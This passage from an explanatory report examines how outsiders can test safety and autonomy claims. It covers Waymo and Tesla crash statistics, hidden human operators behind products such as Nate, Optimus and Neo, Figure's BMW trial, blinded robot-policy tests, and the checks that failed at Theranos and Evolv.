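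The choice of human baseline strongly affects the results for individual cities. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human baseline ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. This is the main reason Waymo's rate is 90% below the baseline in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. The human baseline therefore needs the most scrutiny, though the overall baseline would have to be 5.6 times too high for Waymo's cars to be no better than human drivers.

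Critics can also overstate a fleet's danger by comparing its crashed vehicles with the national crash rate. The United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make an ordinary fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

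### An outside reanalysis

Waymo's employees do most of this research, including the company's main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo responds that its crash counts come from the federal reports and that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis.

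In July 2026, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes (22%).

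Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure comes from two crashes.

Whether Waymo's driverless cars look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depends heavily on which crashes the researchers leave out. Before they limited the sample to police-reported crashes, it included 372 Waymo crashes, or 7.4 per million miles. That is 83% higher than the human rate for police-reported crashes, but it would be a bad comparison because the 372 include many light touches that people would never report.

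One way to check Teoh and colleagues' judgement is to see whether the police were involved in each crash. The police were involved in 16% of the crashes classed as not worth reporting. If the same share of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes involved the police, adding that share back would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate. The police were also absent from about a third of the crashes classed as clearly reportable, which suggests that the original count was not too lenient.

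Injury crashes depend less on this judgement, and here the outside researchers and Waymo almost agree.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless cars | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all locations | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Overall difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The agreement is partly luck. Both of Waymo's overall rates are about two and a half times those of Teoh and colleagues, so the ratio is the same. The San Francisco baselines differ by a factor of five. Some of that difference comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, and much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used a wide urban area that includes Oakland. The overall finding seems robust, but neither side's percentage for San Francisco is very reliable on its own.

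The reanalysis is not fully independent. Its three authors chose the method and the baseline, but Waymo supplied the mileage and crash descriptions, and two of the authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff. A company could leave out a crash or describe it misleadingly, as Cruise did in 2023. Waymo points out that NHTSA can investigate and penalise incomplete reports, and a crash that injures someone usually leaves other witnesses.

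Jang's study compares kinds of crash, so it doesn't need mileage data. Human drivers rear-end other vehicles as often as they are rear-ended. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 0.12 times for every time they were hit. Some of that imbalance could come from driverless cars braking suddenly and causing others to hit them, although Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars no more often than they rear-ended human drivers.

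### Average drivers, easier roads and empty cars

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that this standard is far too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Comparing a car with all drivers and comparing it with sober, attentive ones are both reasonable, as Teoh and colleagues say, but a car can do better than the average driver without being safe.

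A stricter standard, such as matching sober drivers, also takes longer to test. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk people drive only a small share of all miles, removing those crashes lowers the death rate for human driving to about 0.64 per 100 million miles, and the required test distance rises from 275 million miles to about 466 million.

Critics also argue that Waymo drives on easier roads. Analysts object that its cars stay on city streets the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both analyses excluded freeways for humans too, and Waymo's weighting accounts for busy districts. However, neither analysis had human mileage by speed limit or time of day. None of Waymo's cities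 gets much snow, so the results cannot be applied to winters in places like Minneapolis.

Driverless cars often travel empty, so their crashes can injure fewer people. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. Waymo's best reply is that crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less common, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

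### Tesla's supervised cars

Tesla's main safety figures measure its software and a human driver together. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, reports that Tesla promotes FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, it cannot show how safely the car would drive alone, because the software gets credit for crashes the driver prevents.

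The mix of roads can also make one group of drivers look safer than another when both are equally safe. Suppose human drivers and a self-driving fleet both have 1 crash per million miles on highways and 3 on other roads. If people do 40% of their driving on highways, they will average 2.2 crashes per million miles. If the fleet does 70% of its driving on highways, it will average 1.6 and look 27% safer.

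Motorhead reports that city driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the invented rates above, that shift alone would raise the crash rate by about 7%. Federal reports show that Tesla's driver-assistance systems were on in about 950 crashes that set off an airbag in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 in the same period of 2025. Mileage would have had to rise 2.7-fold to keep the crash rate level, and Motorhead argues that it rose by less.

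The causes of fatal crashes are harder to trace. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) identified three more reports of fatal crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was on, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. A system may have been on without causing the crash. Outsiders need the description of what happened to judge the cause, but the redactions remove it.

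### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis are more directly comparable to Waymo's, but there is far less data on them. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Miles driven with an observer should be counted with the supervised figures, because the observer may prevent a crash.

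By late July 2026, Tesla's cars had driven about 380,000 miles with nobody supervising from inside the car, according to 凤凰网科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news item that cites the American site Electrek. That is about 0.14% of Waymo's total. Even if none of those miles had involved a crash, by the rule of three the true crash rate could be as high as 7.9 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS study.

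That month, however, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, described four new federal crash reports from Tesla, one of which classed the event as a remote-operator collision. In November, Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, wrote that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had crashed eight times in its first two months of service.

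Eight crashes would be about the human rate for police-reported crashes if the cars had driven 2 million miles, but ten times that rate if they had driven 200,000. Some of the eight may be as minor as the pothole in Dallas. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. With those figures and unredacted crash descriptions, outsiders could assess the safety of Tesla's robotaxis as they have Waymo's.

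## How can outsiders tell whether a person is doing the machine's work?

The safety record of Tesla's supervised cars is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many crashes the drivers prevented. Other machines are hard to judge for the same reason, but the person helping is often out of sight.

Almost every automated system depends on people. Some train it, for instance by labelling pictures or showing a robot how to fold a shirt, and some supervise it. Others step in when it fails, like the Waymo worker who went to help the taxi stuck at the traffic cones. Sometimes people do the whole task while the audience credits the machine. A company misleads people only when it doesn't disclose this help or understates it.

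Outsiders can find these arrangements hard to tell apart. The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app* (2025) mentions a 2024 report about Amazon's "just walk out" shops, where customers leave without queuing to pay. According to the technology news site The Information, contract workers in India routinely had to step in to make the system work. Amazon disputed this, saying that the workers mostly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of purchases. Shoppers could not have known who was right. The most useful number is the *autonomy rate*, the share of tasks a system completes without human help.

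### Nate's purchases by hand

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to make online shopping quicker. A customer would tap once in the Nate app to buy a pair of trainers, and the company's AI would supposedly choose the size, fill in the address and card details, and confirm the order on the shop's website.

In April 2025 American prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him. He pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The authorities' account of how Nate worked is therefore an allegation, although they quote some of the company's messages and pitch documents.

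According to the complaint by the SEC (2025), an employee of one investment fund successfully bought something through the app before the fund invested. The employee also asked about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". In February 2020 Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% for the customers and websites Nate was aiming at. The fund invested $4 million that April.

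The SEC alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, were completing virtually all of Nate's orders by hand at the time. The employee had asked the right question but had only Saniger's word for the answer. Saniger also qualified his figures, saying they assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world", which sounds more like a projection than a count. It would have been simpler to say how many orders customers placed in the previous week and how many of those a person worked on.

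Nate raised about $34 million more in early 2021. On 11 June, as that round was closing, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts the actual rate at "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors say that Nate used hundreds of contractors, and that Saniger restricted access to an internal "automation rate dashboard" and told staff its figures were a trade secret. The message is stronger evidence than someone's memory of a meeting, but Saniger's lawyers could still dispute what the employee was measuring.

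Prosecutors accept that Nate tried to build the technology. Saniger bought AI from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the AI never completed purchases consistently. In autumn 2021 Nate added bots, programs that could buy only from websites they had been set up for, and these began to handle a significant share of orders. Saniger had dismissed such bots in his pitch to the first investors, writing that they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product".

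The SEC also alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through. It says he gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could promptly complete any orders those people placed later. An investor who kept testing the app at home would have learned little about whether it worked without staff, because the company could identify the investor's orders.

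The investor could have got round the list by ordering from a friend's account. The order would probably still have arrived, but the investor could have timed it. Saniger had told another fund that the average order took ten seconds, and the SEC says manual processing took substantially longer. Placing many orders at once would have been a stronger test. Suppose there are 20 workers and each order takes three minutes. They can finish 20 orders in three minutes, but 200 orders take them half an hour. Overloaded software can also cause delays, so a delay would not prove that people were processing the orders. The investor could then have asked to see what Nate paid its contractors. If software had completed 95% of orders, the company would have needed about a twentieth of the people it takes to process every order by hand.

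### Optimus at the party

Tesla's humanoid robots, called Optimus, served drinks and danced at the company's Cybercab unveiling in October 2024. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* quotes Elon Musk telling the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video". This was true, since the robots were in the room, but people were helping to control them remotely.

At Tesla's Cybercab event, one Optimus robot told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human", according to Fortune (2025). Within days the press had reported the remote operation, and the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). His "of course" suggests that he thought everyone knew, but Gene Munster, an investor who follows technology companies for a living, said he had been "fooled",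 as Bloomberg's *Tesla's Optimus Robots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reports. Kovac's "to some extent" is vague, since it could mean that a person spoke for a robot that was moving by itself, or that a person controlled its arms and hands throughout.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, still provides evidence about the hardware. If a person can pour a drink through a robot, its hands and arms are good enough to pour drinks, and it lacks only the software to do so on its own. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, took roughly this view when he called the event "more a demonstration of degrees of freedom and agility". Munster also thought the event gave a glimpse of the robots' potential. This reading is fair, but software is a large part of what Tesla still has to build.

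Musk has since said that Optimus performed other feats without an operator, and in October 2025 he described its martial arts in one video as "AI, not tele-operated". But a robot without an operator may still not be autonomous. NeuroLogica Blog (2025) distinguishes autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings and choose their actions accordingly, from teleoperated ones and from pre-programmed ones, which repeat a fixed sequence of movements. A robot can also combine these methods, using AI to keep its balance while it performs moves that people chose in advance. Such a robot needs no operator, but it could not respond to an opponent who had not learned the same routine.

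Looking for signs of an operator is unreliable. When one of Tesla's Optimus robots fell over at a demonstration in December 2025, viewers noticed that it had first raised its hands to its head, as if taking off a headset. An operator doing so would explain the gesture, but Tesla has trained its robots on the movements of workers wearing headsets, so the robot could conceivably have learned it from them. Tesla could have settled the matter by publishing a record of the commands the robot received.

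### Neo in the kitchen

In autumn 2025 the robotics company 1X launched Neo, a home robot priced at $20,000. Its launch video drew nearly 30 million views on X, according to Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of Robotics Slop*. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried the robot found that a person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling everything it did.

According to Briefly's summary of the review, *That $20,000 viral humanoid home robot?*, Neo took several minutes to fold a shirt, had trouble opening a refrigerator and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it. These failures suggest that the robot needed more than better software, though a person working through a headset may be clumsier than a good program. The trial was much more informative than the video because the newspaper, rather than 1X, decided whether to publish the near-fall.

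1X openly called its operators "1X Experts", so the arrangement was not a secret like the one alleged at Nate. Someone watching only the video could still have missed that a person was operating the robot. A buyer would have an extra reason to care, because the operator can see into the house. In November 2026, *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026) still described a Neo that does all the housework as a hope for "one day".

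### Figure's robot at BMW

Figure AI, an American company, has published more about its robots' work than most makers of humanoids, but its early claims were overstated. In February 2025 its founder, Brett Adcock, said a "fleet" of Figure's robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson later told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March, one robot had been practising outside production hours at the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It had since moved into live production, but there was still only one robot, doing the same limited task of picking up parts and putting them down.

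That chore became a substantial trial, in which the robot took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them in a fixture for conventional robots to weld. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded over an 11-month deployment. BMW Group's announcement gives almost the same totals but puts the period at ten months. BMW also has an interest in the project looking successful, but it is the customer, and its staff had already contradicted Adcock once.

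The robot loaded three parts at a time, so the total of 90,000 parts makes 30,000 loading cycles, or one for each of the 30,000 cars. "Contributed to the production of 30,000 cars" therefore seems to mean that the robot put three pieces of metal in place for each car. At ten hours a shift, the total of 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that BMW's trial used two robots.

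Figure's robots also had to complete each cycle within 84 seconds. At that speed, 30,000 cycles would take 700 hours, but the robots ran for about 1,250 hours. They may have spent the difference waiting for the rest of the production line, or they may have stopped because something went wrong, but outsiders cannot tell which from the published totals.

The missing figures are the ones that would show how much help the robots needed.

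| Measure | Figure's target | Result Figure published |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds | None |
| All three parts correctly placed | More than 99% of cycles in each shift | None |
| Interventions | Zero per shift | None |

Figure mentions "every intervention logged", so the company presumably knows how many interventions there were. Even a robot that met the accuracy target could have failed in nearly 300 of the 30,000 cycles, or two or three times per ten-hour shift at the average pace. If each failure required a person, the robot would have missed the intervention target on most days.

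The trial is good evidence that a humanoid robot can do one repetitive job in a working factory for months, which a filmed demonstration could not have shown. BMW found it useful enough to continue. In the June 2026 announcement *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says Figure's next model will take unsorted parts from containers and arrange them in the order the assembly line needs. That job involves more variety, so the number of interventions will matter even more.

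### What humanoid robots can do unaided

Gil (2026), in *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, reports that two humanoid robots beat Bolt's 100-metre world record of 9.58 seconds at a competition in Beijing in August. Humanoid robots still struggled to pick up beans with tweezers or open a jar. Taylor describes a sprinter that ran at full speed into a padded wall after the finish because nobody had programmed it to stop, which at least suggests that nobody was steering it.

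Humanoid robots also still struggle with stairs and doors. For Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), a reporter asked researchers from Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics whether their companies' leading robots could handle any set of stairs or doorway. "Not reliably," said Agility's Jonathan Hurst. Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics did not think the problem was "totally solved". Their answers are more believable because both had commercial reasons to give more flattering ones.

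Hurst also thinks robot videos mislead people when the robot looks human, according to Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026). In his view, a dance by a robot arm merely looks cool, but the same dance by a humanoid leads viewers to assume too much about what the robot can do. A person who can do a backflip can almost certainly open a door, but a robot that can do a backflip may not be able to.

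Companies have a strong incentive to film their robots' most impressive feats. The Information's *The New Robotics 'Arms Race'*, published in August 2026, opens with a humanoid that a conservation charity sent to the top of Mount Chimborazo in Ecuador. Outsiders can't judge a robot's autonomy from such a stunt without knowing how much of the way it walked and who was steering.

Some companies disclose when a person is helping. Boston Dynamics acknowledged that a person had remotely piloted its robot on stage in January 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robot Demo vs Reality Tracker (2026)*. The tracker also lists a January film of Figure's newer robot autonomously unloading and reloading a dishwasher in one continuous four-minute run of 61 actions. The film is more useful than a montage, but the kitchen was staged, and New Market Pitch found no case of the task being repeated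 in a customer's home.

### How to count the help

An autonomy rate means little unless the company explains what it counted. Suppose a robot attempts 100 jobs of ten steps each. It finishes 70 alone. An operator briefly corrects one step in each of another 20 and does six jobs entirely. The remaining four are abandoned.

| What the company counts | Autonomy rate |
|---|---|
| Jobs finished without any help, out of all attempts | 70 / 100 = 70% |
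| Jobs finished without any help, out of jobs finished | 70 / 96 = 73% |
| The same, but ignoring brief corrections | 90 / 96 = 94% |
| Steps the robot did itself, out of steps in finished jobs | 880 / 960 = 92% |

All four figures are accurate, but a buyer who wants the housework done without a stranger's help needs the first. Success rates per step make a robot look more reliable than it is, especially on long jobs. If a robot got each of the 61 dishwasher actions right 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would finish the job without a mistake only 54% of the time.

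The number of interventions per hour shows how much human help a system needs. A robot that does 24 jobs an hour and needs help with 1% of them will need a person about once every four hours. A shopping app that needs help at the same rate and handles 1,000 orders an hour will need a person ten times an hour, which is a full-time job if each case takes six minutes. The company also has to define an intervention. Figure's definition covers a person pausing or resetting the robot. Read literally, it would leave out an operator who steers the robot for a moment without stopping it.

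Visitors can spot a robot that is repeating a fixed routine by choosing the task themselves, because it will probably fail if someone moves the cups or asks for a different drink. A teleoperated robot will do very well on this test, since people are good at coping with surprises. Visitors should therefore also ask to see where any operators sit and a log of the commands sent to the robot. Another quick test is to disconnect the robot from the network. If it keeps working, nobody is controlling it over that connection. If it stops, a person may have been controlling it, but some autonomous robots also run their AI on distant computers.

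Uncut footage at real speed also helps, because it shows a buyer whether folding one shirt takes several minutes. The company should state how many runs it recorded, as with films of self-driving cars.

### Blinded tests of robots

Researchers can test robots much more carefully than a visitor can. For example, in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute tested robot policies. These are the programs that turn what a robot sees into movements. The team wanted to see whether a policy first trained on many tasks would learn a new one better than a policy trained on that task alone.

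The team ran about 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, typically with 50 real attempts for each policy on each task. They ran the policies in random order, and the people running the real trials did not know which policy was controlling the robot. Blinding matters because a person resets the objects before every attempt. Someone who hopes one policy will win might unintentionally place a mug where it is easier to grasp, or wait longer before declaring the attempt a failure.

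Policies trained on many tasks needed roughly a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task, and coped better with changed conditions. Toyota's researchers also warned that many robotics studies run too few trials to distinguish a real improvement from luck. If a robot succeeds in 7 out of 10 attempts, its true success rate could be from 35% to 93%, at 95% confidence. With 35 successes out of 50, the range narrows only to 55% to 82%. The researchers were testing their own policies, so the results are not independent, but the study's design made it harder for their hopes to affect the scores.

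*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the testing of robot policies across seven universities. Testers at each one chose their own tasks and surroundings, so no developer could have prepared for every task. They ran two policies on the same task without knowing which was which, then recorded which did better. They made more than 600 of these comparisons among seven policies, all on the same type of robot arm.

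Paired tests can rank policies that were never compared directly. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy a strength, and a policy's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If policy A beats B three times as often as it loses, and B beats C twice as often as it loses, the model gives them strengths of 6, 2 and 1. A should then beat C in 6 comparisons out of 7, or 86%. This assumes that one number can describe a policy, which is doubtful if A is good at handling cups and C is good at handling cloth.

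A high rank doesn't make a policy reliable, since the best of seven policies could still fail at most tasks. RoboArena's arms are also bolted in place, so its results can't be used to check a humanoid maker's claims about walking around a house. Figure or 1X could invite a similar test by lending robots to several laboratories and letting them choose the tasks and publish every attempt, noting each time a person helped.

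## Why did early checks fail, and who found out?

Few of Theranos's investors could have run a blinded test, but some knew the industry and asked sensible questions. PFM, a San Francisco hedge fund that invested in health companies, assigned three analysts to the deal. They found several reasons for doubt, but the fund invested $96 million in 2014.

### PFM's checks

Brian Grossman, who led the investment, testified at Holmes's trial that he had toured the company's laboratory and factory and interviewed a Stanford professor who had helped Holmes start Theranos, according to The Irish Times' *Professional investor tells of being duped by Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. Newsio reports that his written questions in January 2014 covered the technology's accuracy, speed and limitations, among other things. He asked some of them in as many different ways as he could so that there would be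 "no ambiguity". Holmes and Balwani answered that the technology had no limitations.

Grossman also tried to speak to outsiders, since a company that misdescribes its product in a meeting can do the same in writing. He asked to talk to United Healthcare, an insurer whose interest in Theranos had impressed him, but Balwani refused. Balwani also discouraged him from contacting Walgreens, saying that "it wouldn't look good" for investors to be asking about the company.

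Grossman's best check was to have his own blood tested at a Walgreens without telling Theranos. Staff took the blood from a vein, and the results took longer than the four hours the company had promised. According to The Almanac (2021), a local newspaper, Balwani told Grossman that staff had used a vein because one of the tests was highly unusual, and that a laboratory problem with one test had delayed the rest. The visit had revealed two discrepancies, but PFM accepted the company's explanations.

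More visits would have been harder to explain away. If PFM had sent 20 people, it could have expected about eight vein draws at the 40% rate that prosecutors describe, compared with one or two at the rate Theranos was promising Walgreens. PFM could also have sent the same people to a conventional laboratory and roughly compared the results, though this might not have been decisive, since some of Theranos's results agreed with other laboratories' in the Mount Sinai study.

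### Why an investor might ignore doubts

Holmes's lawyer spent much of his cross-examination on PFM's internal emails. One analyst had written that what Theranos claimed to have done in secret "sounds sci-fi to me". Shortly before the deal closed, PFM's team discussed whether the FDA might order Theranos to stop testing. An analyst also wrote that "we already know that" some tests become inaccurate when miniaturised. The defence argued that PFM had understood and accepted the risks.

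A fund can sensibly invest in a company that it expects to fail. If it has a one-in-five chance of multiplying its money by ten and otherwise loses everything, it doubles its money on average, so an analyst's sceptical email need not rule out the investment. But the fund has to estimate those odds, and PFM's estimate depended on what Theranos had told it. Most of the emails concern problems Theranos might have later. Grossman testified that nobody had told him Theranos was already using other companies' machines to run the tests.

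The email about miniaturised tests reflects worse on PFM because it shows that the firm's analysts knew of a limitation before the deal closed. Holmes and Balwani had said there were no limitations, so the analysts had reason to doubt their other answers too.

Investors may also have avoided harder questions for fear of missing the deal. Theranos was private and could choose its investors, so a fund that called Walgreens against Balwani's wishes might have lost its place to one that did not.

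### What Pfizer knew in 2008

Six years earlier, in 2008, Pfizer scientist Shane Weber had reviewed a 15-page Theranos study involving cancer patients and judged nine of its conclusions "not believable", according to Dark Daily. He advised Pfizer against any partnership, as Redwood City Pulse reports, and Pfizer took his advice. Among other drug companies, Schering-Plough found Holmes "cagey" and Celgene dropped Theranos to "stick with the gold standard", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office.

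None of these companies had much reason to warn anyone. Weber's report was internal, and Pfizer had solved its own problem by withdrawing. The investors who later trusted the report with Pfizer's logo could have learned the truth by calling Pfizer, but people rarely check an endorsement they think they already have.

Each new backer then gave the next one a reason to join. Walgreens had seen the drug companies' logos, and later investors could see that Walgreens was offering the tests to its customers. Relying on earlier backers makes a flaw more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose five investors consider a company with a fatal flaw, and each has a 60% chance of finding it. If they all investigate separately, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If the first investigates and the other four rely on that investor, the chance is 40%. The list of backers would look the same to an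 outsider in both cases.

### Employees with part of the picture

Some Theranos employees also objected early. McGinn writes that Ana Arriola, the chief design architect, learned that terminally ill cancer patients in Tennessee were using an early Theranos device at home in a pilot study for Pfizer. She urged Holmes to pause the study until the device was reliable. Holmes refused, and Arriola resigned. Aaron Moore, an engineer, found that the engineering and chemistry groups each tested their own parts of that device but nobody tested the whole system. When he complained about its successor, his boss told him to find another job. He left in 2008.

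Resigning kept these people from taking part in what they thought was wrong, but it also removed the company's critics one at a time. Another engineer, Justin Maxwell, complained that Theranos kept its departments from sharing information, so someone who found a problem could not easily learn whether colleagues had found others. After Tyler Shultz, Erika Cheung and Adam Rosendorff had left, Holmes tried to silence them with threats of lawsuits. At her trial, she admitted she had been "aggressive" and said she regretted it.

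### Evolv's outside test

Evolv, an American company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. Stadiums and schools buy them because visitors do not have to empty their pockets. In 2021 Evolv's chief executive said the system had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives", according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*.

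Unlike Theranos, Evolv allowed outsiders to test its product and publish a report. In October 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a football match in Columbus, Ohio. The conditions were good for a test. By Evolv's account, NCS4 chose three experienced security professionals as evaluators, and the stadium's usual staff ran the scanners on a cold night without special preparation.

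The evaluators scored 41 functions from 0 to 3. NCS4's public report, published in March 2022, gave an average score of 2.84. Evolv described the centre as a "trusted, fully independent third party". There was also a private version of the report, which was 52 pages long compared with 25 for the public one, according to 10TV's *Investigation finds next-gen weapons detection systems used by schools, stadiums may miss*.

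In the private version, the scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for knives. BBC News reports that it missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, or 10 times. IPVM, a security technology trade publication, reports a detection rate of 53% for all knives and zero for some kinds. The two outlets may have counted different sets of knives. With 10 misses in 24 walkthroughs, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate is 22% to 63%. The rate also depends on which knives the testers brought, since the scanner never detected some kinds.

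The scanner also missed a very small pistol on two walkthroughs, for a detection rate of 92%. An evaluator noted that the rate had been 100% before the testers made the task harder.

The public version contained none of this. It reported eight scores for detecting metal weapons as an average of 2.7 and left out the evaluators' recommendation of "full-transparency to potential customers". The overall average was even less informative, because showing a red icon when the connection failed counted as much as finding knives. If all 41 functions count equally, a scanner that misses every knife but does everything else perfectly scores 120 / 41, or 2.93.

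Evolv had helped choose those functions. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* cites emails and drafts showing that Evolv wrote the list and delivered the final version the day before the test. An NCS4 director thought an early version was too short and suggested adding "anything you find yourself frequenting during demos". The final list set no minimum detection rate for knives. Evolv also paid for the test, which neither Evolv nor NCS4 disclosed. Two people familiar with the costs said it cost about $20,000.

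Evolv then marked up at least 14 drafts of the report. In one, an executive changed a statement that items such as umbrellas "will produce false alerts" to "may". NCS4 had not tested umbrellas or laptops, which was a serious gap for schools, where nearly every bag has a laptop.

The evaluators seem to have scored the scanner honestly. The check failed mostly because Evolv controlled what they scored and what the public could read.

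### How the private report came out

Evolv had refused IPVM's request to test the scanner. But NCS4 belongs to a public university, so IPVM could request its documents under public-records law. IPVM obtained more than 1,000 pages and shared them with the BBC, and both published in autumn 2022. IPVM was partly lucky, because when 10TV requested the same report, the university refused and said it had released it to IPVM by mistake.

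Evolv did not dispute the private report's findings. It told IPVM that publishing them would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past its scanners, and that buyers could read the full version if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. It also said it had never asked NCS4 to change a score, but IPVM found an email in which Evolv's marketing chief asked whether the centre could delete one. NCS4 kept that score but removed another that Evolv had called low, saying that the evaluators had not observed the function well enough.

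The security argument has some force, and the BBC itself chose not to say which knives got through. But an overall miss rate for knives would give an attacker little help, and parents and concertgoers could have used it to judge the claim that the scanner found all large knives. The non-disclosure agreement also kept people from sharing their doubts, much as secrecy had at Theranos. A school that read the private report could decide not to buy the scanner, but it could not tell other schools why.

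NCS4 replied that its reports were observations and that it had never claimed to validate products. It said Evolv's marked-up drafts were only a way of collecting feedback. If that is right, Evolv should not have presented the report as "third party validation", and NCS4 could have said so at the time.

That same autumn, a student in Utica, New York, was stabbed after a seven-inch knife passed through an Evolv scanner undetected. The school district stopped using the system. Evolv's co-founder told 10TV that its scanners had detected more than 100,000 concealed weapons in the previous year. Asked how many they might have missed, he said, "I don't know." A venue cannot count the weapons that nobody notices, so only a test with a known number of weapons can show what share the scanners detect.

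Evolv later became subject to a federal order over its marketing, but it has kept growing. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that the company gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026.

### Does the sponsor's money change the result?

Companies fund much good research, so company funding alone does not discredit a test. Researchers have measured the effect of such funding most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The review was published by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

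The sponsored studies had favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as the other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies favoured a product, about 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The ratio for favourable results on whether the product worked was 1.27. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first ratio as low quality and the evidence for the second as moderate.

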